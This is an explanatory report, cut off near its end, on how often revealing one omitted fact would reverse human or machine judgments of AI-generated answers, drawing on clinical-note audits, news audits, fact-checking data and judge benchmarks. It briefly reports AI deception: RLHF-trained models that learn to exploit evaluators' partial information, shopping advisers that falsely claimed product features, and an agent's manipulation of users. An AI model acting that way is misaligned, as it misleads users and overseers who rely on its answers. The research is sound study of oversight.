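# How often one omitted fact flips human judgments of AI-generated answers

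## What it means for an omitted fact to flip a judgment

People judge answers from large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to train the models, rank them, and decide whether to rely on what they produce. The person judging usually sees little besides the question and the answer, so they may approve an answer without noticing that it leaves out something important. The question is how often they would reverse their judgment if someone told them the missing fact.

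In this report, an evaluator is a person who judges an AI answer, whether a paid rater, an expert or an ordinary user. A machine judge is a language model that does the same job. A verdict is a recorded judgment. An omitted fact is a true, relevant statement that the evaluator did not have when giving the first verdict. A verdict flips if the evaluator learns the omitted fact and changes the verdict to its opposite. It does not flip if the evaluator only becomes less sure or switches to "cannot tell". The flip rate is the share of verdicts that flip after a stated intervention, such as showing each evaluator one omitted fact.

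### Who judges AI answers, and what for

Much of this judging is paid work. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). The contractors are often specialists. Recruiters offer civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, and AI companies also want doctors and engineers to teach and grade their models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg's reporting.

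Many verdicts go into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that evaluators prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that nobody can write down a formula for what people want from an answer, so developers use recorded preferences as a stand-in. The textbook's basic pipeline has three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect verdicts and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will like. Finally, they have the language model write answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

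A gap in what evaluators know can therefore affect the trained model. If they approve answers because a drawback wasn't mentioned, the reward model learns to give such answers high scores. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves mathematically that RLHF can go wrong when evaluators have only partial information, and argues that deceptive behaviour is one possible result.

Verdicts are also used to rank models. Visitors to Arena, a public website, compare models and vote, and their votes shape its leaderboard. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that every major AI lab uses Arena and that its paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Other judging is less formal, as when a doctor reads a model's draft of a clinical note before signing it, or a customer decides whether to follow a chatbot's shopping advice. Nobody averages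 these verdicts with anyone else's, so a mistaken one directly affects a decision.

### What counts as a flip

The simplest verdict is accept or reject. Many applications collect it with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the doctor gives the same kind of verdict by signing or refusing to sign. A flip is a change from accept to reject or the reverse.

A preference verdict picks the better of two answers. Lambert describes the usual format as a five-point scale that runs from strongly preferring answer A to strongly preferring answer B, with a tie in the middle. Some early RLHF work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, and then reduced the result to a two-way signal. A preference flips if the evaluator favoured A before learning the fact and favours B afterwards; a move from A to a tie is not a flip. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other, so both can be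 wrong. If both leave out the same fact, learning it may lower the evaluator's opinion of them equally and leave the preference unchanged, even though the evaluator would now reject either answer on its own.

An omitted fact can flip a score only if a cut-off divides the scale into opposing judgments. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a model rate the safety of health and financial advice on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then with a particular user's profile. With the profile, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users, and from 5 to 4 for moderately vulnerable users with health questions. Both drops count as flips if the cut-off is between 4 and 5, but only the larger one does if it is between 3 and 4. A flip rate for scores therefore means little unless the researcher fixes the cut-off before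 looking at the data. These figures are averages from a model that received a whole profile at once, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate how often people's judgments flip.

Automated fact-checking already has a similar definition. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, studied systems that split a long AI answer into single claims and check each one. Splitting can remove context. From a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, a system might extract "John Smith supports government regulations", find that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare, and mark the claim false. Earlier researchers had asked annotators whether a claim had enough context, which is subjective. Metropolitansky and Larson instead write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, gather evidence for each version separately,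 and compare the verdicts. They count missing context as a problem "only if its inclusion would change the verdict from true to false", or the reverse. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount passes, because the phrase could refer to only one court.

The test is harder to apply to human evaluators because people do not always give the same verdict twice. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their comparisons after three days, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some recorded verdicts reflect no real preference. Some flips that follow a new fact would therefore have happened without it.

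### One answer, one fact, several outcomes

Suppose someone with a sore knee asks a chatbot about ibuprofen. According to the answer, ibuprofen relieves pain and inflammation, adults can take 200 to 400 milligrams up to three times a day, and taking it with food is easier on the stomach. All of this is accurate, and an evaluator accepts the answer. A researcher then tells the evaluator one fact it left out: ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take warfarin, a blood thinner. The evaluator then judges the answer again.

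One evaluator now rejects the answer, reasoning that people with sore knees are often old, that older people often take blood thinners, and that advice on a dose has to include this warning. A second drops from 90% to 65% sure that the answer is acceptable, but still accepts it because the leaflet in the packet carries the warning. A third thinks the risk is too remote to matter in a short answer and stays as confident as before. Only the first evaluator's change, from accept to reject, is a flip and counts toward the flip rate. A study that recorded only verdicts would miss the second evaluator's drop in confidence.

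A pharmacist might also stand by the first verdict, but for a different reason. They already knew about the warfarin interaction when they accepted the answer, so although the answer left it out, it was not an omitted fact for them. Including such cases would lower the flip rate.

Another reasonable response is that nobody can judge the answer without knowing what else the user takes. Counting that as a flip would inflate the rate, so an experiment has to offer "cannot tell" as a separate choice. Even then, people may underuse it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people shown AI advice suspended judgment less often, even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy.

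The ibuprofen answer is a half-truth in the sense that it is accurate but misleads some readers by omission. *Beware of deception* (2023) uses the term only for intentional omissions. Its example is a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census, which hid the fact that the government would supply them. Intent doesn't affect the count of flips, because the evaluator lacks the same fact whether or not it was left out deliberately.

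A flip can be corrective or harmful. If the user takes warfarin, an evaluator who switches to rejecting the answer has replaced a wrong verdict with a right one, so the flip is corrective. If the user is a healthy twenty-year-old on no medication, the evaluator has rejected a serviceable answer, and the flip is harmful.

### The world, the user and the sources

It is a fact about the world that ibuprofen and warfarin interact, and a fact about the user's situation that this user takes warfarin. An evaluator who learns about the prescription but has never heard of the interaction has no reason to change the judgment, while one who learns only about the interaction has some reason for doubt. An experiment that reveals one fact at a time could therefore record few flips, even if the two facts together would persuade almost anyone.

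Facts about the user matter for many questions. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Is coffee good for you?", where an answer about antioxidants and alertness may be fine for most people but unacceptable for a user with certain health conditions, such as hypertension. The researchers had three language models screen 3,580 queries from collections used to test AI systems, and all three classified 1,881 of the queries as needing more context for a good answer.

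An omitted fact can also concern the answer's sources. An evaluator who learned that the dosing advice for ibuprofen came from a different drug's leaflet would lose the grounds for trusting it, even though the answer's wording had not changed. Such facts may flip many judgments, since evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to treat the number of references as a sign of quality, whether or not the references were credible.

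Telling evaluators who wrote an answer is different from giving them an omitted fact. The ibuprofen answer is equally accurate and equally incomplete whether a nurse or a model wrote it, so an evaluator who changes the verdict after learning the author's identity is responding to the author. Experimenters can prevent this by withholding the label, as *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) did when experts rated advice from both Reddit users and models.

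The distinction is not always clear, because who produced an answer can be real evidence when the evaluator can't check its content, and a hidden motive certainly is. After researchers disclosed an AI agent's manipulation in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants' ratings of the agent fell by 0.85 standard deviations for being ethical, 0.78 for being reliable and 0.52 for being capable. Participants were rating the agent rather than an answer, but they had learned something that bears on whether to believe the agent. A workable rule is to ask whether the added fact would give a careful evaluator a reason to think the answer wrong, incomplete or badly supported for this user. Knowing that the author had an incentive to mislead passes that test, while a bare "written by AI" label mostly does not.

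### Why "how often" has no single answer

Suppose evaluators initially accept 1,000 answers, 50 of which omit something serious. If a researcher reveals the missing fact for those 50 and 40 verdicts flip, the flip rate is 80% among answers with a serious omission and 4% among all 1,000 answers. Both figures are correct, but they describe different sets of answers, so quoting either in a headline without naming the set would mislead readers.

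The choice of facts matters as much. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the latter half of the user's last message in a set of medical conversations to see whether models would notice that information was missing. When he audited 33 of the shortened messages, 14 were still answerable. He shortened questions rather than answers, but in either case mechanical deletion often removes information that nobody needed. A critic who looks for the single most damaging fact will produce far more flips than a procedure that picks relevant facts at random, and a developer defending a product might pick facts that produce hardly any. Even a deliberate search for important facts turns up some unimportant ones. Malaviya and colleagues supplied context through follow-up questions written by language models, and human annotators judged about 76% of a sample of these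 questions to be important.

How often an omitted fact flips a judgment also depends on the evaluator. In Afrasyab's study, two independent clinicians judged whether each of the same 50 replies had dealt properly with the missing information. One approved 52% and the other 70%, while four machine judges approved between 66% and 84%. Strict evaluators have already rejected many of the answers that a damaging fact might have overturned, so they have fewer acceptances to reverse than lenient evaluators, though lenient evaluators may also dismiss the fact. Machine judges cannot simply replace people here. Those in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) were good at catching added or altered content in AI-written clinical notes but close to chance at catching omissions.

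No published study appears to have given people one omitted fact about each of a set of AI answers and counted how many verdicts flipped. The nearest is an experiment in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which 200 people consulted AI shopping advisers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the service again. For an adviser that the researchers had trained on immediate feedback, the mean rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65. The spread of ratings also widened, as one would expect if some people's opinions fell sharply while others' held. But we can't tell from the mean how many individual ratings changed from favorable to unfavorable. The buyers also learned an outcome, and models trained this way sometimes claimed features that a product lacked, so part of the fall may reflect false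 claims rather than omissions. Any estimate of the flip rate therefore has to rest on five kinds of indirect evidence: audits of AI-written text, research on fact-checking, experiments on how people update their beliefs, trials that gave evaluators extra information, and data on how inconsistently raters judge.

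## How often AI answers omit facts that matter, and whether evaluators notice

Learning about an omission can flip an evaluator's verdict only if the answer left out an important fact and the evaluator had not already taken the omission into account. Audits of AI-written text show how often answers omit facts, but there is much less evidence on how often evaluators notice.

### Omissions in clinical notes

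The best measurements of omissions come from studies of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft a clinical note for the clinician to correct and sign. An auditor can compare the note with a transcript of what the doctor and patient said, and few other AI answers come with such a record.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. No real patients took part. A language model searched every note for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute those that looked important. The panel upheld 618 findings, and 177 of the notes (31.3%) contained at least one. The 31.3% covers errors of every kind, including invented patient names and physical examinations that never took place. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings, and 15.4% of the notes contained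 at least one. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the advice based on this diagnosis but omitted the diagnosis itself.

Omissions were a much larger share of the errors in three earlier audits that Fox and colleagues review. Biro and colleagues had doctors read scripted consultations aloud to two AI scribes, and omissions accounted for 54% of one product's errors and 83% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues audited five products and found a share of 76.3%. Kernberg and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts, and the share was 86.3%. These percentages don't measure how often notes contain omissions, because a scribe that made only two errors in a hundred notes, both omissions, would have a share of 100%.

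Part of the gap between 23.1% and these higher shares probably comes from how strictly each audit reviewed its candidates. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the census, reports that the panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. It is easier to prove that a dose is wrong than that a note needed a particular fact. When Fox and colleagues reviewed a fifth of the notes again, the share with an upheld failure of any kind ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard they applied.

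The 15.4% is probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. Two clinicians checked samples of the panel's decisions and agreed with 32 of the 33 findings it had upheld. They also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors, which suggests that the panel rejected some real ones. It could also mean that clinicians tend to agree with whatever error they are shown.

Doctors who assessed notes of their own visits reported a similar figure. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians tried an AI scribe for two months and evaluated 356 of its drafts. They reported omissions in 64 of them (18%). The survey defined an omission as information the physician would have included when writing the note without AI, so each physician applied a personal standard. Most omissions were minor. On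 a scale of potential harm from 0 to 5, the physicians rated 45 of the 64 at 1 or 2 and only 7 at 4 or 5, so about 2% of all drafts had a serious omission. One omission with a low rating was the patient's use of supplements, and one with the highest rating was a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

These physicians had been in the room and usually reviewed the draft the same day, so only a later reader, such as a colleague, would lack the omitted information.

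Many omissions don't matter. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, audited 50 AI drafts at a hospital in Seoul and found six omissions. Six physicians had also written notes by hand for the same patients, which gave 36 notes to compare with the six incomplete drafts. In 21 of those notes, the physician had left out the same item as the model. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were not critical to safety. That is plausible, but the physicians typically spent little more than a minute on a note and may have forgotten important items in their hurry. Either way, a physician who would have left an item out is unlikely to reject a draft for lacking it.

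*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, and in one collection missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. An evaluator who rejected every incomplete note would reject nearly all of them, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

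Summaries of patient records show a similar pattern. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) analysed physicians' written comments on 147 AI summaries. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information 5 times. One physician pointed out that a summary omitted a kidney transplant assessment mentioned in one of the source notes. The tool used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 that could process only a few notes at once, so a current model might do better. But newer tools still omit information. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study from May 2026 in which AI notes often lacked important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted.

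### Missing context in news answers

The most extensive count outside medicine is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) with the BBC. In mid-2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 2,700 answers to questions about the news from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One criterion was context, meaning the facts and opinions that make an answer fair and that a non-expert needs to understand it fully.

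The EBU and BBC found significant problems with context in 14% of the answers. The rate was 23% for Copilot and around 10% for each of the other three assistants. It ranged from 4% to 24% across broadcasters. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, so chance explains some of that spread, and some journalists were probably stricter than others.

In one example, ChatGPT was asked whether climate change was getting better. It answered that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. That is about one in nine. But the scientists in the cited source had recorded 219 events and had enough information to investigate only 29. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or about six in seven. The word "analysed" was wrong, strictly speaking, but both numbers were correct, and a reader without the source had no reason to doubt them. Anyone who accepted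 the answer as a fair picture would have good grounds to reject it after learning that the scientists had investigated only 29 events.

Other omissions were milder. Several assistants reported an early estimate that the earthquake in Myanmar might have killed between 10,000 and 100,000 people. One of them left out that this range had a probability of only 35% in the US Geological Survey's model.

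### Who decides that a fact matters

All these rates depend on someone's judgment that the missing fact was important. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests how well such judgments agree, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two graders each call 60% of facts critical and 40% minor. If they graded at random in those proportions, they would agree on 52% of the facts (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). With a kappa of 0.177 they would agree on about 60%, and with a kappa of 0.662 on about 84%.

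*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports two kappas for agreement between language models on the importance of clinical details. Two models grading without written instructions reached only 0.177, while two with a written rubric reached 0.662. The rubric defined a critical error as one that could plausibly change treatment or safety, a supporting error as one that makes the record worse without changing what happens next, and a peripheral error as one with no plausible consequence. The rubric may not explain the whole improvement, because the graders and the items also changed. The first pair were successive models from one family and graded 171 details, whereas the second pair came from different families and graded 683.

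Graders who use the same rubric can also agree and still be wrong. Both models graded more severely with the rubric than without it. Two clinicians later applied the same rubric to 32 findings from the census. They matched the original grades in 25 cases and were never more than one grade away, but one clinician tended to grade higher and the other lower.

Context made a bigger difference in another check, in which a physician who had co-written the benchmark graded ten missing facts that an automated system had labelled critical. Without seeing the system's labels, the physician called only one critical. The number rose to six after a second look that took in more of the context, and the physician considered all ten clinically relevant. A flip rate "for critical omissions" could therefore describe different sets of answers, depending on who graded the facts and how much of the case they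 considered.

### Whether human reviewers notice a gap

Reviewers can't report the errors they missed, but researchers can measure misses by planting known errors in a text and counting how many the reviewers catch. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with AI-drafted messages to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the reviewing physicians caught a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors.

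If that result holds more widely, people miss most errors of both kinds and are not especially bad at noticing omissions. Kahl and colleagues instead write that missing information is harder to detect than invented information, but they did not measure detection. Their physicians mentioned omissions about nine times as often as inventions, and that ratio depends on both how often each error occurred and how easily the physicians spotted it.

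Whether reviewers notice errors depends heavily on the material they have. Published rates at which people catch errors range from about 25% to 92%, and the physicians in Biro's study were at the low end, perhaps partly because they did not have the source document. Without a transcript to check against, a reviewer has to think of the missing fact unprompted. People also tend to assume that the information in front of them is enough, which psychologists call the illusion of information adequacy.

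An invented detail at least gives the reviewer a statement to check against what they know. In the Seoul audit, one draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who edited this draft removed the claim, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This is only a single case.

Everyday review may be less careful than review in a study. Physicians in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues left 143 of 960 AI notes unedited, though they may not have missed anything, since most notes in the pilot had no reported problems. In the news audit, feedback from journalists suggested that checking a single answer could take several hours. The EBU and BBC consider it very unlikely that an ordinary user would spend that long.

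These figures give a very rough estimate of how many answers pass with an important omission. Physicians found serious omissions in 2% of the notes in the pilot. If reviewers without first-hand knowledge missed two-thirds to three-quarters of these, about 1.3% to 1.5% of all notes would pass with a serious omission. The same calculation for news answers, starting from 14%, gives roughly 9% to 10.5%. The catch rate comes from patient messages, however, and may not apply to notes or news answers. Some evaluators would also keep their verdict after learning the omitted fact, so even if an experimenter revealed every omission, probably only a small minority of all verdicts would flip.

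Evaluators who notice a flaw do not always reject the answer. Physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues also had to mark each summary as positive or negative, and some gave a positive mark and then criticised the same summary in their written comments.

### Why machine judges miss gaps

Developers increasingly use machine judges because human review is slow. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that these judges have difficulty with omissions, using a benchmark of 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair contains a clean note and a copy with one error. The researchers removed a fact in 298 of the copies and added or altered something in the other 202. A machine judge assesses each note against the transcript, and the main measure is how often it gives the flawed copy the lower score. Ties count as half, so guessing would produce 0.5.

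The researchers tried eight versions of the judge, which scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A judge has a harder task in practice, because it is given one note and no clean copy for comparison. When asked for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness, the judges flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones. With false alarms limited to 10%, the best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

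These judges could not reason before answering. When the researchers allowed one of them extensive reasoning, its score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67, still far below its score on additions. A judge from a second model family showed the same gap between additions and omissions, although it was somewhat better at flagging single notes.

The weakness also appears outside medicine. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. They scored the answers using F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed lines and wrongly reported ones. The best of the 14 models averaged 71.2. Three of the models also looked for inserted lines, and scored about 99 on poems and at least 86 on code. For deleted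 lines, the same three scored from about 30 to 74 on poems and from 29 to 40 on code. All these models are well over a year old, and current ones may do better.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. The model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no text to attend to. In support of this, they found that putting a visible marker wherever a line was missing improved performance by 35.7% on average. Such markers can't help with checking real answers, because anyone who could place them would already know where the gaps were.

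In a more recent experiment, *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) deleted a required step from worked solutions to maths problems and asked four small models whether the answer followed. They passed 78% to 99% of the incomplete solutions. This looks even worse for machine judges but is harder to interpret because, as Madiraju points out, a judge can reasonably pass a solution if the missing step is easy to infer from the rest. A fairer comparison comes from the largest model, which flagged 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step.

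Replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with a series of specific ones helped most in the clinical benchmark. A model first reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation. A model then records whether each fact is present in the note. On pairs held back for testing, this method scored 0.79 on omissions, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best of the ordinary judges.

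When an ordinary judge received a list of this kind but still gave one overall score, its result rose only from 0.57 to 0.63. Most of the benefit came from requiring a separate verdict on every fact. One missing fact in a list of nearly 40 barely changes an overall impression or an average. Clean notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The researchers therefore flagged a note whenever any critical fact was missing. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A cheaper version, which put the whole procedure into one prompt and gave the model time to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

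Even these methods miss most omissions. They did worst when the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, such as an examination finding that was left out of the examination section but mentioned in the doctor's reasoning. The first method caught none of the 57 omissions of this type, and the second caught 4. On real notes from the scribe census, both methods found more omissions but also raised far more false alarms, flagging 22.4% and 44.2% of the notes in which the panel had found no error.

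A more basic limit is that evaluators need a source for the list of facts. For a clinical note, that source is the transcript, which shows what the note could have included. A general question about ibuprofen has no equivalent document. If neither the question nor the answer mentions warfarin, the evaluator needs outside knowledge, or a critique from someone who has it, to list the interaction between the two drugs.

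### What evaluators reward instead

Evaluators who can't tell whether an answer is complete may judge it by how complete it looks. In *Plausibility as Failure*, three academics rated answers from four chatbots over three rounds. They tended to be more satisfied with longer and denser answers, and treated even irrelevant extra details as a benefit. One evaluator complained that a response was "too brief" although the researchers considered it clear and complete. Answers to a question about bus passengers' rights ranged from 386 to 1,551 words, and the researchers found that information quality did not increase with length.

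The study had three evaluators and 23 questions, so it can't show how common this habit is. The habit is somewhat reasonable. Copilot gave the shortest answers in the news audit and had the most problems with missing context, and the Swedish broadcaster SVT thought the two were probably connected. But length is an unreliable guide. Journalists at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found that ChatGPT's long answers seemed comprehensive at first, and noticed the errors and missing nuance only when they looked more closely. Evaluators may therefore be more likely to approve of a long answer with one serious gap than a short answer with the same gap, so their approval of the long answer could fall further when they learn the missing fact.

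Evaluators differ in how much they penalize an answer for omitting a fact. In *Plausibility as Failure*, three evaluators rated the relevance of an AI answer to a request for help planning a train journey to a meeting. The first gave it the lowest possible score because it contained no actual train schedule. The second also noticed that the schedule was missing, as was the cost of the trip, but gave a middling score. The third gave the highest score and made no comment. Judging by the other two scores, the third evaluator might have reversed their verdict or only softened it if someone had pointed out the missing schedule.

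## What fact-checking shows about a single missing piece of evidence

Some fact-checkers lower a claim's rating for what it leaves out, so their ratings give a first idea of how often omissions matter. Researchers have also deleted single pieces of evidence to see whether a verdict still holds. Both deal with short claims, mostly political or based on Wikipedia, and not with AI answers.

### Ratings that count omissions

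The American fact-checking site PolitiFact rates claims on a six-point scale called the Truth-O-Meter. A claim is True only if it is accurate and "there's nothing significant missing". A Mostly True claim needs clarification or additional information. A Half True claim is partially accurate but leaves out important details or takes things out of context. A Mostly False claim contains some truth but ignores critical facts that would give a different impression. The definitions of the two lowest ratings, False and Pants on Fire, do not mention omissions.

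In 2010, PolitiFact reported that about 20% of its first 1,500 ratings were Half True. *Half-truths fill the air* (Adair, 2012) put the share at 22% of the site's national ratings and 32% of its ratings of campaign advertisements. PolitiFact rated 18% of the advertisements False or Pants on Fire, compared with 29% overall. Campaigns may prefer a misleading selection of facts to an outright falsehood.

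These figures don't measure how often claims omit something important, because the Half True rating also covers claims that are partly wrong, and some claims with important omissions are rated Mostly True or Mostly False. One of Adair's examples of a Half True claim comes from a Mitt Romney advertisement, which said that Barack Obama had refused seven times to stop China's cheating. Obama had chosen not to act on currency manipulation, but the advertisement left out that he had acted on trade in other ways. Another Half True claim, from an Obama advertisement, was half wrong. It said that Romney and Paul Ryan had both backed proposals to ban abortion even in cases of rape or incest, which was accurate for Ryan but was not Romney's position.

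PolitiFact also chooses what to check. It has told readers that it checks only claims "we're curious or suspicious about", and Ballotpedia quotes it as selecting "the most newsworthy and significant ones". Claims that make a journalist suspicious probably mislead more often than ordinary claims. Angie Drobnic Holan, a former editor of PolitiFact, liked to say that its Truth-O-Meter "is not a scientific instrument".

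### Deleting one phrase or sentence

A Half True rating doesn't show whether a single missing fact decided it. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of single facts by deleting them. They used three public collections, FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, which pair claims with Wikipedia sentences that support or refute them. They trained three language models to judge the claims and kept only the cases that all three got right with the full evidence.

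Software then deleted one item from the evidence, either a whole sentence or a grammatically optional word or phrase, such as a date, number or adjective. For example, the evidence refutes the claim that the film *Colombiana* came out on 1 October 2001 because it gives the date as 1 October 2011. Without the year, the evidence is not enough to judge the claim. Other deletions make no difference, such as removing the four-year length of Efraim Diveroli's federal prison sentence when the claim is only that he received one.

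The researchers gave the shortened evidence to the three models and sorted the cases into three groups. In the first, all three models still classified the evidence as sufficient, in the second, all three classified it as insufficient, and in the third, they disagreed. Three human annotators then judged whether the remaining evidence was enough in 1,000 cases from each group. The annotators had passed a qualification test and were told not to use their own knowledge of the subject. Their majority judgment became the label for each case in the resulting dataset, SufficientFacts.

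The annotators found the remaining evidence insufficient in 2,225 of the 3,000 cases, or 74%. The rate varied greatly with how the models had reacted:

| Models' reaction to the shortened evidence | Insufficient after losing a sentence | Insufficient after losing a word or phrase | Insufficient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three found it sufficient | 69% | 26% | 43% |
| They disagreed | 82% | 82% | 82% |
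| All three found it insufficient | 93% | 99.8% | 97% |
| All cases | 81% | 69% | 74% |

The 74% depends on the decision to take equally many cases from each group. If a, b and c are the shares of all possible deletions that fall into the three groups, in the order of the table, the overall rate is

rate = 0.43a + 0.82b + 0.97c

With a third of the cases in each group, the overall rate is 74%. It would be 52% if the models had found the evidence sufficient after 80% of all deletions, with 10% in each of the other groups, and 90% if the last group had 80% of the cases and the others 10% each. To measure a natural rate, a researcher would have to delete items at random and ask people about all of them, or weight each group by its real size.

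None of the 2,225 cases is a flip, either. The annotators' alternative to a settled verdict was "not enough information", which corresponds to "cannot tell". Atanasova and colleagues chose deletions that would not turn supporting evidence into refuting evidence, which all but ruled out reversals. The original verdicts also came from the collections' labels, so nobody changed their own mind. The experiment estimates how often a justified verdict needs one particular piece of evidence. Someone who accepts an incomplete AI answer, by contrast, has already reached a verdict, perhaps by assuming that nothing important was missing.

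The annotators agreed unusually well, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of the kappa statistic for more than two graders) of 0.81. Annotators who judged the truth of claims reached 0.68 for FEVER and 0.63 for HoVer. The language models that graded clinical details without a rubric agreed far less than the annotators here. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but these annotators had a much narrower question. They had one claim and a short piece of evidence, and they could ignore everything else they knew. It is easier to agree on whether a particular conclusion follows without a fact than on whether that fact is important in general.

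### How machines handle missing evidence

The experiment tested three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, that are now mainly of historical interest. They were worst at detecting that an important adverb was missing (21% accuracy) and best at detecting a missing date (63%). Newer tests show that a model's ability to detect insufficient evidence still depends heavily on the examples it was trained on.

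Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained a fact-checking model on examples in which "not enough information" always came with an empty placeholder instead of evidence. The model scored perfectly on new cases of the same kind. It failed on all 54 cases in which human annotators had confirmed that the evidence was on topic but incomplete, usually by judging that the evidence supported the claim. Training on related but insufficient passages raised the success rate to 69%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, handled the hard cases well without special training, but its performance also collapsed after training on placeholders alone.

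A fact-checking system can also report missing evidence when nothing is missing. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, checked 293 claims using an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. With small collections of evidence to search, the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence could settle. In 33 of these cases, the model had the complete evidence. The model itself abstained in 15 of them, and in the other 18 the system's automatic checks overturned its verdict.

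One of the claims was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The model concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The automatic checks found no supporting passage and changed the verdict to "not enough information". A researcher who took such verdicts as a sign of missing facts would look for omissions that don't exist.

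### From "true" to "half true"

Half-truth detection is closer to the question of flips, because it starts with a claim that has already passed a fact-check. In *The Missing Parts*, Tang, Wang and Tung (2025) built a dataset for this task, PolitiFact-Hidden, from 14,994 claims that PolitiFact had checked. They reduced the six ratings to three by keeping True, merging Mostly True and Half True into "half-true", and merging the other three into "false". Mostly False claims therefore count as false, even though PolitiFact defines them partly by the critical facts they ignore.

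Each PolitiFact article contains evidence and a ruling that explains the rating. Tang and colleagues separated the two and had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, label each sentence of the evidence. A relevant sentence is "presented" if the claim states or clearly implies its content, and "hidden" otherwise. When people checked 50 of these labels, they agreed with 88%.

Most hidden evidence is harmless, so the dataset also records each claim's intent, the conclusion a reader is likely to draw from it. In one example, a politician says that unemployment is at its lowest in half a century and that this proves the government's economic policies are working. The hidden evidence is that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, that many discouraged workers had dropped out of the count, and that hotels and shops were hiring strongly. Tang and colleagues call the first two facts critical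 hidden evidence because, unlike the third, they undermine the claim that the policies are working.

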